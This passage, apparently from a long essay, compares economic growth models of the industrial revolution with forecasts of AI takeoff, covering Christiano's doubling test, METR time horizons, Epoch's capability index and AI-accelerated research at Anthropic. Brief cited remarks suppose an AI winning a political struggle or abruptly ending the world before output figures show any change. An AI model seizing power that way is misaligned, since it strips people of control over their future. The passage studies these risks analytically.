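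This works only because the number of goods in Koppl and colleagues' equation never falls. If people forget things faster than they invent them, as may have happened in Tasmania, a low P can mean decline or permanent stagnation. The model's good fit to world output is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model uses actual population figures as an input. And it predicts only that something will happen eventually, which would have been equally true in 50,000 BC.

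Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, tries to test directly whether the modern population surge came from a late break or from much older conditions. He extends a model by mathematical biologist Joel Cohen in which the number of people the world can support rises as population grows, because each new person can also work and cooperate. Stutz adds the growing difficulty of supplying a large population. He concludes that long pre-industrial development determined the recent surge, and that no sudden break around 1800 was necessary.

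Under Stutz's model, a forecaster would have needed to measure the gap between the actual population and the number of people that society could support. Nobody could have observed this gap in 1700, and ecologists still argue about how to define it. Stutz also judges the model by how closely it follows population from 1750 to 2012. A close match shows that a smooth process starting in the year 1 can produce the modern curve, but it doesn't show that anyone could have identified that process from the data available beforehand.

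### A determined outcome that nobody could forecast

The revolution could have been inevitable without being predictable. Roodman's two simulations without random shocks show why. In one, growth explodes around 1800, while in the other it never takes off. Each of the four inputs in his simulated economy depreciates at a fixed annual rate: 0.1% for technology, 3% for capital, and 2% each for population and skills.

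The economy stays the same when new investment exactly replaces these losses. Roodman shows that, for plausible values, this balance is unstable. An economy slightly above the balance point produces and invests a little more, which moves it further away, while one slightly below can't replace what it loses and shrinks. The two starting values, 0.03117 and 0.03107, differ by only 0.3% but are on opposite sides of that point.

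Both histories are deterministic, so someone who knew the equations and the exact starting values could have calculated the outcome in advance, though Roodman finds no way to do it except by running the simulation. But no estimate for the distant past is accurate to anything like 0.3%, so in practice the forecaster couldn't say whether there would be a take-off, let alone when.

Roodman chose the starting values to produce an explosion around 1800, so the simulation shows only what can happen. The simulated economy is hard to forecast from its starting point because it begins so close to the dividing line. A century before the explosion, it must be well clear of the line, with all its inputs growing, and a forecaster who could measure them would find the job much easier. A deterministic process also need not be this sensitive to its starting values. In Hansen and Prescott's model, halving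 the starting productivity of the factory technology delays the revolution by only 58 years.

### Journals, patents, coal and steam

Most of the variables in these models could not be measured in 1700. Hanson suggests that a forecaster might have looked instead for some small activity that was already growing unusually fast. If each growth mode starts as a tiny part of the old economy, then something should have been growing at the industrial rate long before the whole economy did. On his estimates, that activity would have doubled every 6 to 15 years.

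His best candidate is scientific publishing, for which he uses figures from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. The numbers of scientific journals and scientific societies both doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750, and since about 1750 the number of journals has doubled every 15 years. These are growth rates of 2.3% and 4.7% a year, at a time when world output took about a century to double.

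Whether journals sped up before national output depends on the measure of output. The change in journal growth around 1750 came about thirty years before the 1781 break in Crafts and Mills's trend for total British output, and about seventy years before the 1822 break for output per person. But English output per person had already grown rapidly from 1663 to 1707, when scientific journals were just beginning, with the first two appearing in 1665. A forecaster in 1700 would have had 35 years of data on a handful of titles, covering little more than one doubling.

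A forecaster in 1750 would have had a better series but would still have faced a long wait. In Hanson's plain sum of exponentials, industry becomes the largest part of the world economy in 1903. The forecaster would have had to believe that the number of journals would keep doubling every 15 years until then, growing more than a thousandfold, and that it was related to the production of cloth and iron. Koppl and colleagues, who credit the industrial revolution to tinkering, would presumably doubt that relationship.

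Patents, coal output and the efficiency of steam engines are more closely connected to production. Patents record what inventors expected to profit from, so they come closest to measuring the rewards for invention in Jones's model. But their number also depends on what a patent costs and how well courts enforce it, so it can rise because the law improved rather than because people invented more. Coal output tracks the escape from dependence on land that Wrigley describes. However, households also burned coal for heat, so a growing London would have needed more of it even without factories.

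Engine efficiency is the closest match to the cost gap in Hansen and Prescott's model. An observer could compare the cost of an engine's coal with the cost of fodder for horses doing the same pumping, and see how close the engine was to paying for itself. This comparison would not have helped in 1700, because Thomas Newcomen did not build his first engine until 1712. After that, an observer could have followed the engine's progress towards adoption, first at coal mines, where fuel was cheapest, and then elsewhere. That would have supported a forecast about pumping, and perhaps about power in general. To forecast a lasting rise in world growth, the observer would also have had to guess how many other uses people would find for engines.

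### How many fast-growing things led nowhere?

All four candidates come from people who already knew that the industrial revolution had happened. Hanson first estimated the growth rate of industry and then looked for earlier activities with a similar rate. He found that the number of journals doubled every 15 years, important discoveries every 20 and American engineers every 10. He also notes that broad measures of scientific activity grow faster than narrow ones. With so many measures to choose from, at least one was likely to match, and Hanson himself calls the match only weak evidence.

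A fair test would list everything that was growing quickly at some date and count how many of those things went on to transform the economy. The list would include London's population and Holland's output, which each grew by about 1.5% a year for decades before slowing. The number of journals grew faster than either, but a high percentage rate means little for something new, since going from two titles to four is growth of 100%.

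Hanson writes that the world economy has seen thousands of large changes and that only a handful were fundamental. Suppose that 3 changes out of 3,000 began a new growth mode. Before any further evidence, a promising activity would have a 0.1% chance of being one of those 3. A sign twenty times as common among them as among the rest would raise that chance to about 2%.

To do much better, a forecaster would have needed a reason to think one particular activity would escape the usual slowdown. Coal was such a reason, but Smith, Malthus and Ricardo all missed it, even though Britain already burned a lot of it.

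## How is the industrial revolution used in arguments about AI takeoff?

Many AI forecasters treat the industrial revolution as evidence about what AI might do to growth, but draw different lessons from it. Some argue that growth has sped up many times before, so it could easily do so again. Others argue that growth jumps from one mode to the next, so another jump could be sudden and very large. A third argument is that past accelerations were gradual, so people should see the next one coming. Some writers make more than one of these arguments, though it is hard to reconcile a sudden jump with a long, visible build-up.

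### Acceleration as the normal state of affairs

Roodman's model forecasts infinite output around 2047, but his own conclusion is much looser. In his study for Open Philanthropy, he writes that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and that the future might bring an explosion larger than the industrial revolution, a collapse caused by environmental damage or an AI disaster, or some mixture. In a comment on Garfinkel's review, he adds that giving his model even a little weight in a conventional forecast makes extreme outcomes more likely. The size of the increase depends on that weight. Someone who gives the model a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise expects steady growth, gets about a 5% chance of an explosion by 2047.

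Christiano once made a bolder version of the argument, writing in *Hyperbolic growth* that the best bet was that acceleration would eventually resume. He sketched a path in which world output doubles in the ten years to 2035, again in the next five, and within a single year by 2043, though he had little idea whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he says this path was only his single most likely guess, and that what he takes from history is closer to "maybe, maybe not".

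Christiano thinks the long record is still enough to overturn the common assumption that the future will resemble the last few decades. It also leads him to dismiss the argument that ours can't be the most important century because most centuries aren't. He then looks at what is happening in technology. He says this conclusion would hold even if he agreed with Garfinkel on every point they dispute.

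Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, also uses the history to answer an objection. Some people say that transformative AI would break a long pattern of constant growth, so anyone who predicts it this century needs exceptionally strong evidence. Karnofsky replies that constant growth is a recent pattern. His reply holds whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps, although he thinks it is a bit weaker if growth came in jumps. He expects explosive growth mainly because of economic theory rather than history, since most growth models imply it if machines take over both research and production.

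Christiano suggests giving acceleration a significant probability during each doubling of output. In his list of doublings since the year 1, the next doubling was shorter than the last in six of nine cases, but not in the two most recent. A commenter on his post points out that the world economy grew by about 6% a year in 1965 and by only about 3.5% three doublings later. The commenter can find no earlier case of three doublings without a rise in the growth rate, and suggests the growth rate may have peaked. Christiano agrees that decades of slower growth should raise the odds of stagnation.

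Counting past accelerations also assumes that whatever caused them is still at work. There is a good reason to think that it isn't.

### Why the feedback stopped

In his essay *1960*, on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander explains how the loop between people and ideas broke down. Population growth has a limit, and once technology improved faster than that limit, output per person began to rise. Machines partly made up for the shortage of people by letting each worker produce more. But Alexander writes that "tractors can't invent things", so extra machines did not speed up research as extra people had.

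Then richer people began having fewer children than they could afford, a change called the demographic transition. Extra output now raised living standards instead of population. Rich countries kept research growing by sending more people to college and into laboratories, but they also used up the easier discoveries. On Alexander's account, growth therefore stopped accelerating and became steady, in about 1900 in Britain and about 1960 worldwide.

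The difference shows up clearly in the equations. Suppose, as in Kremer's general model, that research output depends on the number of researchers with exponent ψ and on existing technology with exponent φ. If the number of researchers grows at a fixed rate n, technology settles down to growing at the rate

$$\frac{\psi\,n}{1-\phi}$$

With ψ at 1 and φ at 0, technology grows by 2% a year if the number of researchers (n) also grows by 2% a year. If n stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls towards zero. The equation does not link n to output, so a richer world does not automatically get more researchers.

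Alexander thinks AI could restore the link by turning money into researchers again. Let N be the number of AI systems, and suppose that they can do every kind of work. Output is then A times N, where A is the level of technology. If people spend a share s of output on building more systems, their number grows at the rate

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = sA$$

Any improvement in technology now raises the growth rate itself. This only requires AI systems to be numerous and able to do research, not smarter than people.

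The result depends heavily on AI being able to replace people rather than assist them. When a reader suggested that AI would help researchers long before doing research itself, Alexander agreed but doubted this would be enough. He says that if one AI doubles a researcher's progress, adding a second may not triple it.

Whether growth accelerates also depends on how much of the economy relies on inputs that nobody can make more of, such as land, some minerals, or jobs that people insist on keeping for themselves. These fixed inputs hold growth back, as land does in Kremer's model. With ψ at 1 and the φ implied by modern American research, growth would accelerate only if these inputs earned less than about a third of output. Restoring the old feedback therefore makes acceleration possible, but whether it happens depends on numbers that aren't in the pre-industrial record.

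### Davidson's case against extrapolating the curve

Tom Davidson, who wrote Coefficient Giving's report on explosive growth, at first thought Roodman's model deserved more weight than standard forecasts, but he later changed his mind. His original reasons were that the model used far more history and was meant to explain growth instead of assuming it.

Davidson's main criticism of Roodman's model is that it in effect assumes more output always means more people, which has not been true since about 1880. Models in which growth depends on the number of researchers can explain both the earlier acceleration and the steady growth since, so he trusts them by default. If population stabilises, they forecast that growth will gradually slow. He would switch to Roodman's model if output again determined the number of minds at work, as it could with advanced AI.

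This makes the model a poor guide to when AI will arrive. AI forecasters need to know when the feedback will restart, but the model only describes how growth behaves while the feedback is running. Extrapolating the curve to 2047 assumes that the feedback has already restarted.

Davidson also objects that the curve starts from too high a growth rate, 7% in 2020, when the richest economies were growing by about 2%. Going from 2% to 7% means doubling the growth rate about 1.8 times, and going from 7% to 24% takes another 1.8 doublings. So the curve begins about halfway to a growth rate that would count as explosive, and it skips the slower half of the journey. The effect on the dates is large:

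| Growth rate assumed for 2020 | Median year in which growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|
| 7% (Roodman's fit) | 2043 |
| 3.5% (recent world average) | about 2075 |
| 2% (recent growth in rich economies) | 2110 or later |

Davidson calls these adjustments crude and warns that they may go too far if recent growth has been unusually slow. But the same problem appears in simpler versions of the trend. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes a hyperbola on which an economy growing at 1% a year is about 200 years from infinite growth. Growth of about 5% a year in the mid-1960s would put that date around 2005, while the 3.6% of the 2010s puts it around 2070, so the forecast date moved 65 years later in about half a century.

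A reader asked Davidson why adding AIs that do research would speed up growth when the human population has more than quadrupled since 1880 without doing so. He answered that new ideas keep getting harder to find, so the number of researchers has to keep rising to hold growth steady. Growth speeds up only if extra output also produces extra researchers. This is a good answer, but the case for acceleration now rests on a theory about ideas and on what AI will be able to do. The long growth record makes such an acceleration easier to take seriously, but Davidson thinks we can learn little else about AI from it.

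### A jump to a new growth mode

Karnofsky offers growth modes as an alternative if the smooth curve is wrong. A world that switched from foraging to farming and then to industry might switch again, and Hanson projects that the next mode would double output within weeks. Karnofsky says both accounts allow a dramatic acceleration this century. He admits there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern in their timing or speed, but calls Hanson's projection a reasonable best guess if they do.

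Garfinkel draws nearly the opposite lesson from similar history. If the industrial revolution was a one-off change, no long-run trend was leading to it, and none is leading to another. He concludes that there is less reason to expect a future growth explosion than people might otherwise suppose. Unlike Hanson, he doesn't have to assume that something keeps producing new growth modes, but he can't rule it out.

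AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) says that a sharp departure from earlier growth trends would suggest that new technologies can sometimes change the whole world economy by themselves. That would be a useful precedent for AI. But AI Impacts says it has no considered view on whether growth did depart from trend, and in its rough plot of output against doubling time, the industrial revolution is almost exactly on trend.

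The most obvious objection to forecasting from growth modes is that there have been so few of them. On Hanson's estimates, hunting lasted 8.9 doublings of output and farming about 7.5. Output has doubled roughly seven more times since 1765. If new modes arrive at a constant rate per doubling, and we start with no idea whether that rate is large or small, the chance of a new mode is about 8% during the next doubling and about 15% during the next two, which would take about forty years at recent growth rates. But with only two completed modes, the underlying chance per doubling could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 18%.

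Christiano replies that he doesn't need to count revolutions. He thinks growth speeds up somewhat randomly, on a timescale set by the current doubling time, so every doubling provides some evidence. This gives him a larger sample, but the cases are not independent, because several of the doublings on his list belong to the same industrial revolution and the feedback between output and population may explain nearly all the earlier ones. A small sample is still enough for the modest version of the argument, because one industrial revolution shows that the world's growth rate can rise severalfold. But one case is far too little evidence to estimate how often that happens or how large the next rise would be.

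### Christiano's doubling test

People use "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" loosely, so in 2018 Christiano proposed a definition that anyone can check against output figures. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow faster than it ever has.

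Any hyperbola with a B of 2 or less passes the test, so the test doesn't separate smooth curves from singularities. How much notice people get also depends on B. If B is 1, the gap between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling is two years. With Roodman's estimate of 0.55, the gap is about five and a half years.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, checked whether history fits this pattern. He looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without having previously doubled within four times that many years. He used Wikipedia's series for gross world product, most of which comes from DeLong, and found two exceptions. One is the abrupt doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other is the doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC, which took 6,000 years when there was no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. Records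 that old are sparse, but output before then had been growing so slowly that doubling at the latest rate would have taken about 45,000 years.

The three centuries after 1300 were also nearly an exception, because output doubled during them but had not doubled over the previous 1,200 years. They don't count as one because output had doubled during the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Part of the growth after 1300 was a recovery from a fall in output between 1100 and 1300.

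The prehistoric exceptions depend on very little data. In a comment on another of Kokotajlo's essays, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Christiano lists the usual population estimates for fewer dates: 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 14 million in 3000 BC and 50 million in 1000 BC. If population grew steadily between those dates, it doubled in about 3,900 years during the first period and about 1,100 years during the second, a ratio of 3.6, so the change after 3000 BC passes the test. Adding Kremer's figures of 5 million for 5000 BC and 7 million for 4000 BC restores the abrupt doubling, but both apparently come from the single speculative paragraph that Garfinkel traced. Even without them, the start of farming fails the test because population had grown so little before 10,000 BC.

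### Was the industrial revolution a slow takeoff?

The industrial revolution passes the test. The table compares three successive doublings of world output in Roodman's series, assuming steady growth between his estimates, with the doublings on Christiano's list.

| Doubling | Roodman's series | Christiano's list |
|---|---|---|
| Ending in the 1760s | about 250 years (to 1767) | 195 years (to 1765) |
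| Ending in the mid-nineteenth century | 103 years (to 1870) | 95 years (to 1860) |
| Ending around 1900 | 33 years (to 1903) | 40 years (to 1900) |

In Roodman's series, the 33-year doubling was about 3.1 times as fast as the one before it, so the acceleration counts as slow. On Christiano's list the ratio is 2.4. But if output in 1700 was 25% higher than Roodman's figure, which is the edge of HYDE's margin of error for population that year, the earlier doubling took 132 years and the ratio rises to 3.98, almost at the threshold between slow and fast. Growth probably sped up during the eighteenth century instead of staying constant, which would shorten the earlier doubling and bring the ratio further below the threshold. Even so, a test meant to separate two very different kinds of takeoff nearly misclassifies the best-documented transition because of one uncertain number.

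For a 33-year doubling, the test requires an earlier doubling that took no more than 133 years. World output first doubled that quickly around 1828, which gave some forty years of warning before the 33-year doubling began in 1870. Anyone waiting for this sign would have seen it only after steam engines had been pumping water from mines for more than a century. If the fast doubling took one year instead of 33, and the rest of the timeline shrank in proportion, the warning would be about fifteen months.

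### Would AI show up in world output first?

Christiano expects a slow takeoff mainly because he thinks that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that changes the economy almost as much. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the claim that the worse AI would have nearly the same impact. He says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery of humans but far less than 10% of the impact. He expects world output to stay on trend until AI abruptly ends the world.

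Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for economic usefulness, whereas developers will select AI for that. Yudkowsky thinks this merely assumes a smooth path. He adds that regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from showing up in the output figures. Vaccine developers could already finish a design in a day, he argues, so finishing one in an hour would make little difference while approval takes so long.

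The history of steam partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Newcomen's early engines wasted fuel but still earned money at coal mines, as Christiano would predict for a worse version of a later technology. But they had almost no visible effect on world output for a hundred years, which fits Yudkowsky's point about adoption. Neither fact helps much with their main disagreement, which is whether AI could go from having little effect to being overwhelmingly powerful before people had time to put it to use.

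Christiano allows that growth could look sudden if a small part of the economy far outpaces the rest. He imagines an automated sector that doubles every year or two. When it reaches a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. He doubts this would be abrupt enough to fail his test. A simple calculation supports him, within limits. Suppose the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, the AI sector triples every year, and total output is the sum of the two.

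| Years before the first one-year doubling | AI sector's share of output | Growth of total output over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 6% |
| 3 | 4% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 23% |
| 1 | 25% | 52% |
| 0 | 49% | 100% |

Output grows by a factor of about 2.2 in the four years before the one-year doubling begins, so this counts as a slow takeoff, though someone watching world output would have only three or four years' notice. If the AI sector quadrupled every year, output would grow by a factor of only about 1.7 in those four years, and the takeoff would count as fast. The takeoff counts as fast if the AI sector grows by a factor of more than about 3.2 a year.

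However, simple addition may be the wrong assumption. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually and still have no major effect on output until it is close to transforming everything. The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how the slow parts of a process limit the gains from speeding up the rest. If AI does half of the steps instantly and people do the other half at their usual pace, the process goes only twice as fast. Automating 90% of the steps makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Steady progress in automation can therefore produce most of its gains near the end.

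The industrial economy may have behaved differently. Hanson estimates that industry and farming helped each other, which made the transition much more gradual than if their contributions had simply added up. If AI likewise makes the remaining human work more valuable early on, its effects should show sooner. The industrial revolution can't settle whether AI will fit with other work in this way.

### What world averages leave out

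Kokotajlo thinks world output is the wrong thing to watch, even if it does accelerate gradually. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its old path. For many people outside Europe, the decisive change had already happened. Kokotajlo argues that AI could similarly bring a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, before anything unusual appears in growth figures. For example, an AI might win a political struggle faster than companies can build the factories needed to raise world output.

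This is a fair criticism of using growth as an alarm, but the conquest of the Americas is an imperfect parallel. Europeans won with ships, guns, local alliances and diseases, long before they had factories, so the conquest was not an early effect of the technologies that later raised growth. Kokotajlo advises against relying heavily on the comparison and says that other historical cases might be better analogies for AI.

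Christiano's reply is that growth was already unusual in the places where the change was happening. He cites estimates from the Maddison Project for the population of the area that is now the United Kingdom:

| Period | Population at the end | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 3.9 million | 0.14% |
| 1500–1700 | 8.6 million | 0.39% |
| 1700–1820 | 21.2 million | 0.76% |

He considers even the 0.14% very fast for its time because it lasted five centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that the most advanced country's output is a better guide than the world's. But an observer would have had to know which country to watch. Spain was far more powerful than England in 1500 but grew by only 0.13% a year over the next two centuries.

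They also disagreed about what an observer in 1700 would have concluded from world figures. Kokotajlo's series, taken from Wikipedia, shows output growing by 0.12% a year from 1600 to 1650 and by 0.40% from 1650 to 1700. He thought 1700 was the first date when someone could reasonably have suspected a new growth mode, because earlier bursts looked like recovery from disasters. Roodman's series has no estimate for 1650 and shows only slow growth over the whole century, so the evidence of a speedup depends on that one data point.

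Christiano translated Kokotajlo's reading into modern terms. American output would double in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then double again in seven. A cautious observer would accept that growth had entered a new mode only at the end of those seven years, although events would have become obviously strange before then. Christiano said this wouldn't surprise him. Kokotajlo still thought faster scenarios were plausible, but he came to see the industrial revolution as weaker support for his view that the decisive moment can come well before growth accelerates.

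## What can present AI trends say about a coming transition?

In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked forecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up sharply by 2029. It measured progress by effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use that power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would start growing three times as fast, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%.

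A trend that is equally likely with or without a coming transition has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change either forecaster's probability. A ratio of 1.5 would raise the expert's probability from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 27% (1.5 to 4), and the superforecaster's from 8% to about 12%.

### Output and revenue

World output today looks most like British output per person between 1707 and 1822, which stayed on one slow trend despite steam engines and cotton mills. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. Average world growth in Roodman's series differed by about that much between the 1990s and the 2010s, so a change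 of that size would be hard to attribute to AI.

The economics blog Noahpinion said in September 2026 that AI had improved rapidly in every kind of mental work and yet the world "remains much the same". That is weak evidence against a takeoff. In the earlier example of an AI sector that triples every year, total output is growing by only 4% a year five years before it doubles in a single year. Steady output growth makes a takeoff next year less likely, but has little bearing on whether one happens in 2031.

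The comparison with Britain fails on the speed of adoption, because nothing in the eighteenth-century economy grew nearly as fast as AI revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

Part of the rise from 3.2 to 8 may come from a changing mix of companies. Todd points out that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster even if neither company does. This is Hanson's sum of exponentials on a small scale. Suppose OpenAI's revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and Anthropic's tenfold. Their combined revenue would match 2025's 4.7-fold growth if Anthropic started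 that year with 18% of the total. Anthropic would have ended the year with 39%, and the total would then grow about sixfold in 2026. The changing mix would therefore explain roughly two-fifths of the increase from 4.7 to 8.

Fast revenue growth may not turn into fast growth for the whole economy. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* argues that once a technology becomes useful enough to adopt in a line of work, it usually raises productivity there quickly and then stops raising it. Electrification and computer-controlled machines both followed this pattern. The factories in Hansen and Prescott's model are an economy-wide version of it. If AI becomes worth adopting in one industry after another, total output could grow smoothly and only a little faster than before, even if many individual industries change abruptly.

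### METR's forecast for November 2025

AI capability measures are more like measures of steam engine efficiency, but there is no way to convert a benchmark score into a cost as people could convert an engine's efficiency into the cost of pumping water.

METR's time horizon comes closest. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. For example, speeding up a Python program with a graphics chip takes a specialist about eight hours, according to the programming blog emptysqua.re. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR reported that the best models' horizon had been doubling about every 207 days.

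This is a fairer back-test than any of those on the industrial revolution, because METR published the trend before the outcome. The best model at the time was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later, or 1.32 doublings, so the horizon should have grown 2.5-fold. METR (2026) gives results for both models on an older set of 170 tasks and a revised set of 228. The table shows horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

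| | Revised tasks | Older tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 (32–106) | 56 (28–94) |
| Forecast for November 2025 | 150 (80–264) | 140 (70–234) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 (170–729) | 289 (110–1,268) |
| Doubling time between the two models | 113 days | 115 days |

Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice the forecast on both sets of tasks. On the revised tasks, even the bottom of its range is above the central forecast of 150 minutes. But if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of its range, the forecast becomes 264 minutes, which is well inside the range for Opus 4.5. On the older tasks, even the central forecast is inside Opus 4.5's range. The results favour a speed-up, but they don't rule out steady doubling every 207 days.

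The overlap probably makes the evidence look weaker than it is. METR's intervals reflect how much a score might change with a new set of tasks. But METR tested both models on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would have raised both horizons, and much of the error would cancel when we compare them. Kwa and colleagues also suspected a recent acceleration before Opus 4.5's result, so the idea was not invented to explain it.

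A correction in the other direction came in March 2026, when METR changed its statistical modelling in a way that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If we take the full 20% off Opus 4.5's horizon, it falls to 256 minutes, and the low end of its range falls to 136 minutes, which is below the central forecast. The doubling time is then 130 days, still much shorter than 207.

The choice of tasks matters even more for some models. The same forecast gives a horizon of about 100 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR estimated 138 minutes on the older tasks and 214 on the revised ones, so GPT-5's horizon was either about 40% above the forecast or about double it. Revising the tasks also lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The trend became steeper because the older models' horizons fell while GPT-5's rose. METR had timed people on only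 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and estimated the times for the rest. The problem of choosing tasks is much like the dispute over how much weight to give cotton when measuring British industry.

Since 2019, horizons have doubled every 196 days on either set of tasks. Since 2024, they have doubled every 109 days on the older set and every 89 days on the revised one. Doubling every 196 days is 3.6-fold growth a year, and doubling every 89 days is about 17-fold. Two-year forecasts from the revised set therefore differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on whether the trend starts in 2019 or 2024.

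The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that either trend describes real work. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He also cites OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks, where the length of task that its models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months at one company is a short record, but the comparison is the right one because a transition also depends on messy work. The METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) share some of this concern. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they say that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

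### A step or a steeper slope

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, it estimated growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Growth therefore sped up once and has since been steady, much like British total output after 1781, whereas hyperbolic growth would have kept speeding up.

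But "steady" means less for an index than for output. A doubling of world output is a doubling whether we count in dollars or in tonnes of grain, while nobody knows how much capability a point of ECI represents. Cunningham and colleagues treat each extra point as multiplying capability by about 2.7, which makes 15 points a year exponential growth. If we treat the score itself as the amount of capability, growth is slowing, because going from 150 to 165 is a 10% gain and going from 165 to 180 is only 9%. A scale exponent estimated from such a series would mostly reflect the choice of scale.

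AI progress may have sped up again at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there in late 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing researchers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

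The estimate depends heavily on METR's choice of method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic could also be pulling ahead of other developers, as England was pulling ahead in 1750 while the world average barely moved, though on a smaller scale.

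The blogger Zvi adds, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that a single jump from Anthropic's Mythos models, with no change in the rate of progress, could also explain the data from public models alone. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well.

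English output per person showed both a one-off jump, after the Black Death, and a steeper slope, after 1822. The two are hard to tell apart soon after a change. According to dprkay, METR's recent trend is 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. A one-off jump of 14 points followed by growth at the old rate would also have added 29 points after a year. Six months later, the steeper slope would be 7 points ahead. Two versions of the same model can differ by more than 1.5 points, so an observer would probably need much of those six months to tell which change had happened.

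We can check METR's figure against estimates of growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and that the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows 2.7-fold. These imply a rise of about 17 points a year, close to what Epoch measured. If compute keeps growing at the same pace, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 30-fold a year for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast. It would have to grow 8- or 9-fold for the index to rise 1.4 times as fast, the figure METR gets from all developers. The highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite is 10-fold, so a 30-fold gain is hard to believe. Either the 1.4 figure is closer to the truth or the index no longer tracks effective compute as it did, perhaps because companies now rely more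 on other kinds of training.

### How strong is the feedback?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. One example is Anthropic's index of the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, based on ratings by its own models.

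The rise in AI's share of research steps resembles the early growth of scientific journals. It is a better indicator in one respect, because it measures part of a feedback like the one in Kremer's theory, with AI researchers in place of people. But unlike a count of journals, a share can't exceed 100%, so it can't repeat its 26-fold rise in six months, and the work left to people is probably the hardest for AI to do. The share also doesn't measure the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the steps instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

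Estimates of the actual speed-up have risen quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model, found no sustained twofold speed-up. According to Zvi, that card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, the card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7, and METR put it at 1.9 six weeks after the Opus card. The three figures are not independent evidence that the speed-up is growing. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes more of Anthropic's unreleased models.

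A speed-up of any size could still fade, so Cunningham and colleagues ask when it would sustain itself. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stop growing. In earlier terms, the scale exponent for algorithmic efficiency has to be above zero. Their condition is

$$r \times u \times k > 1$$

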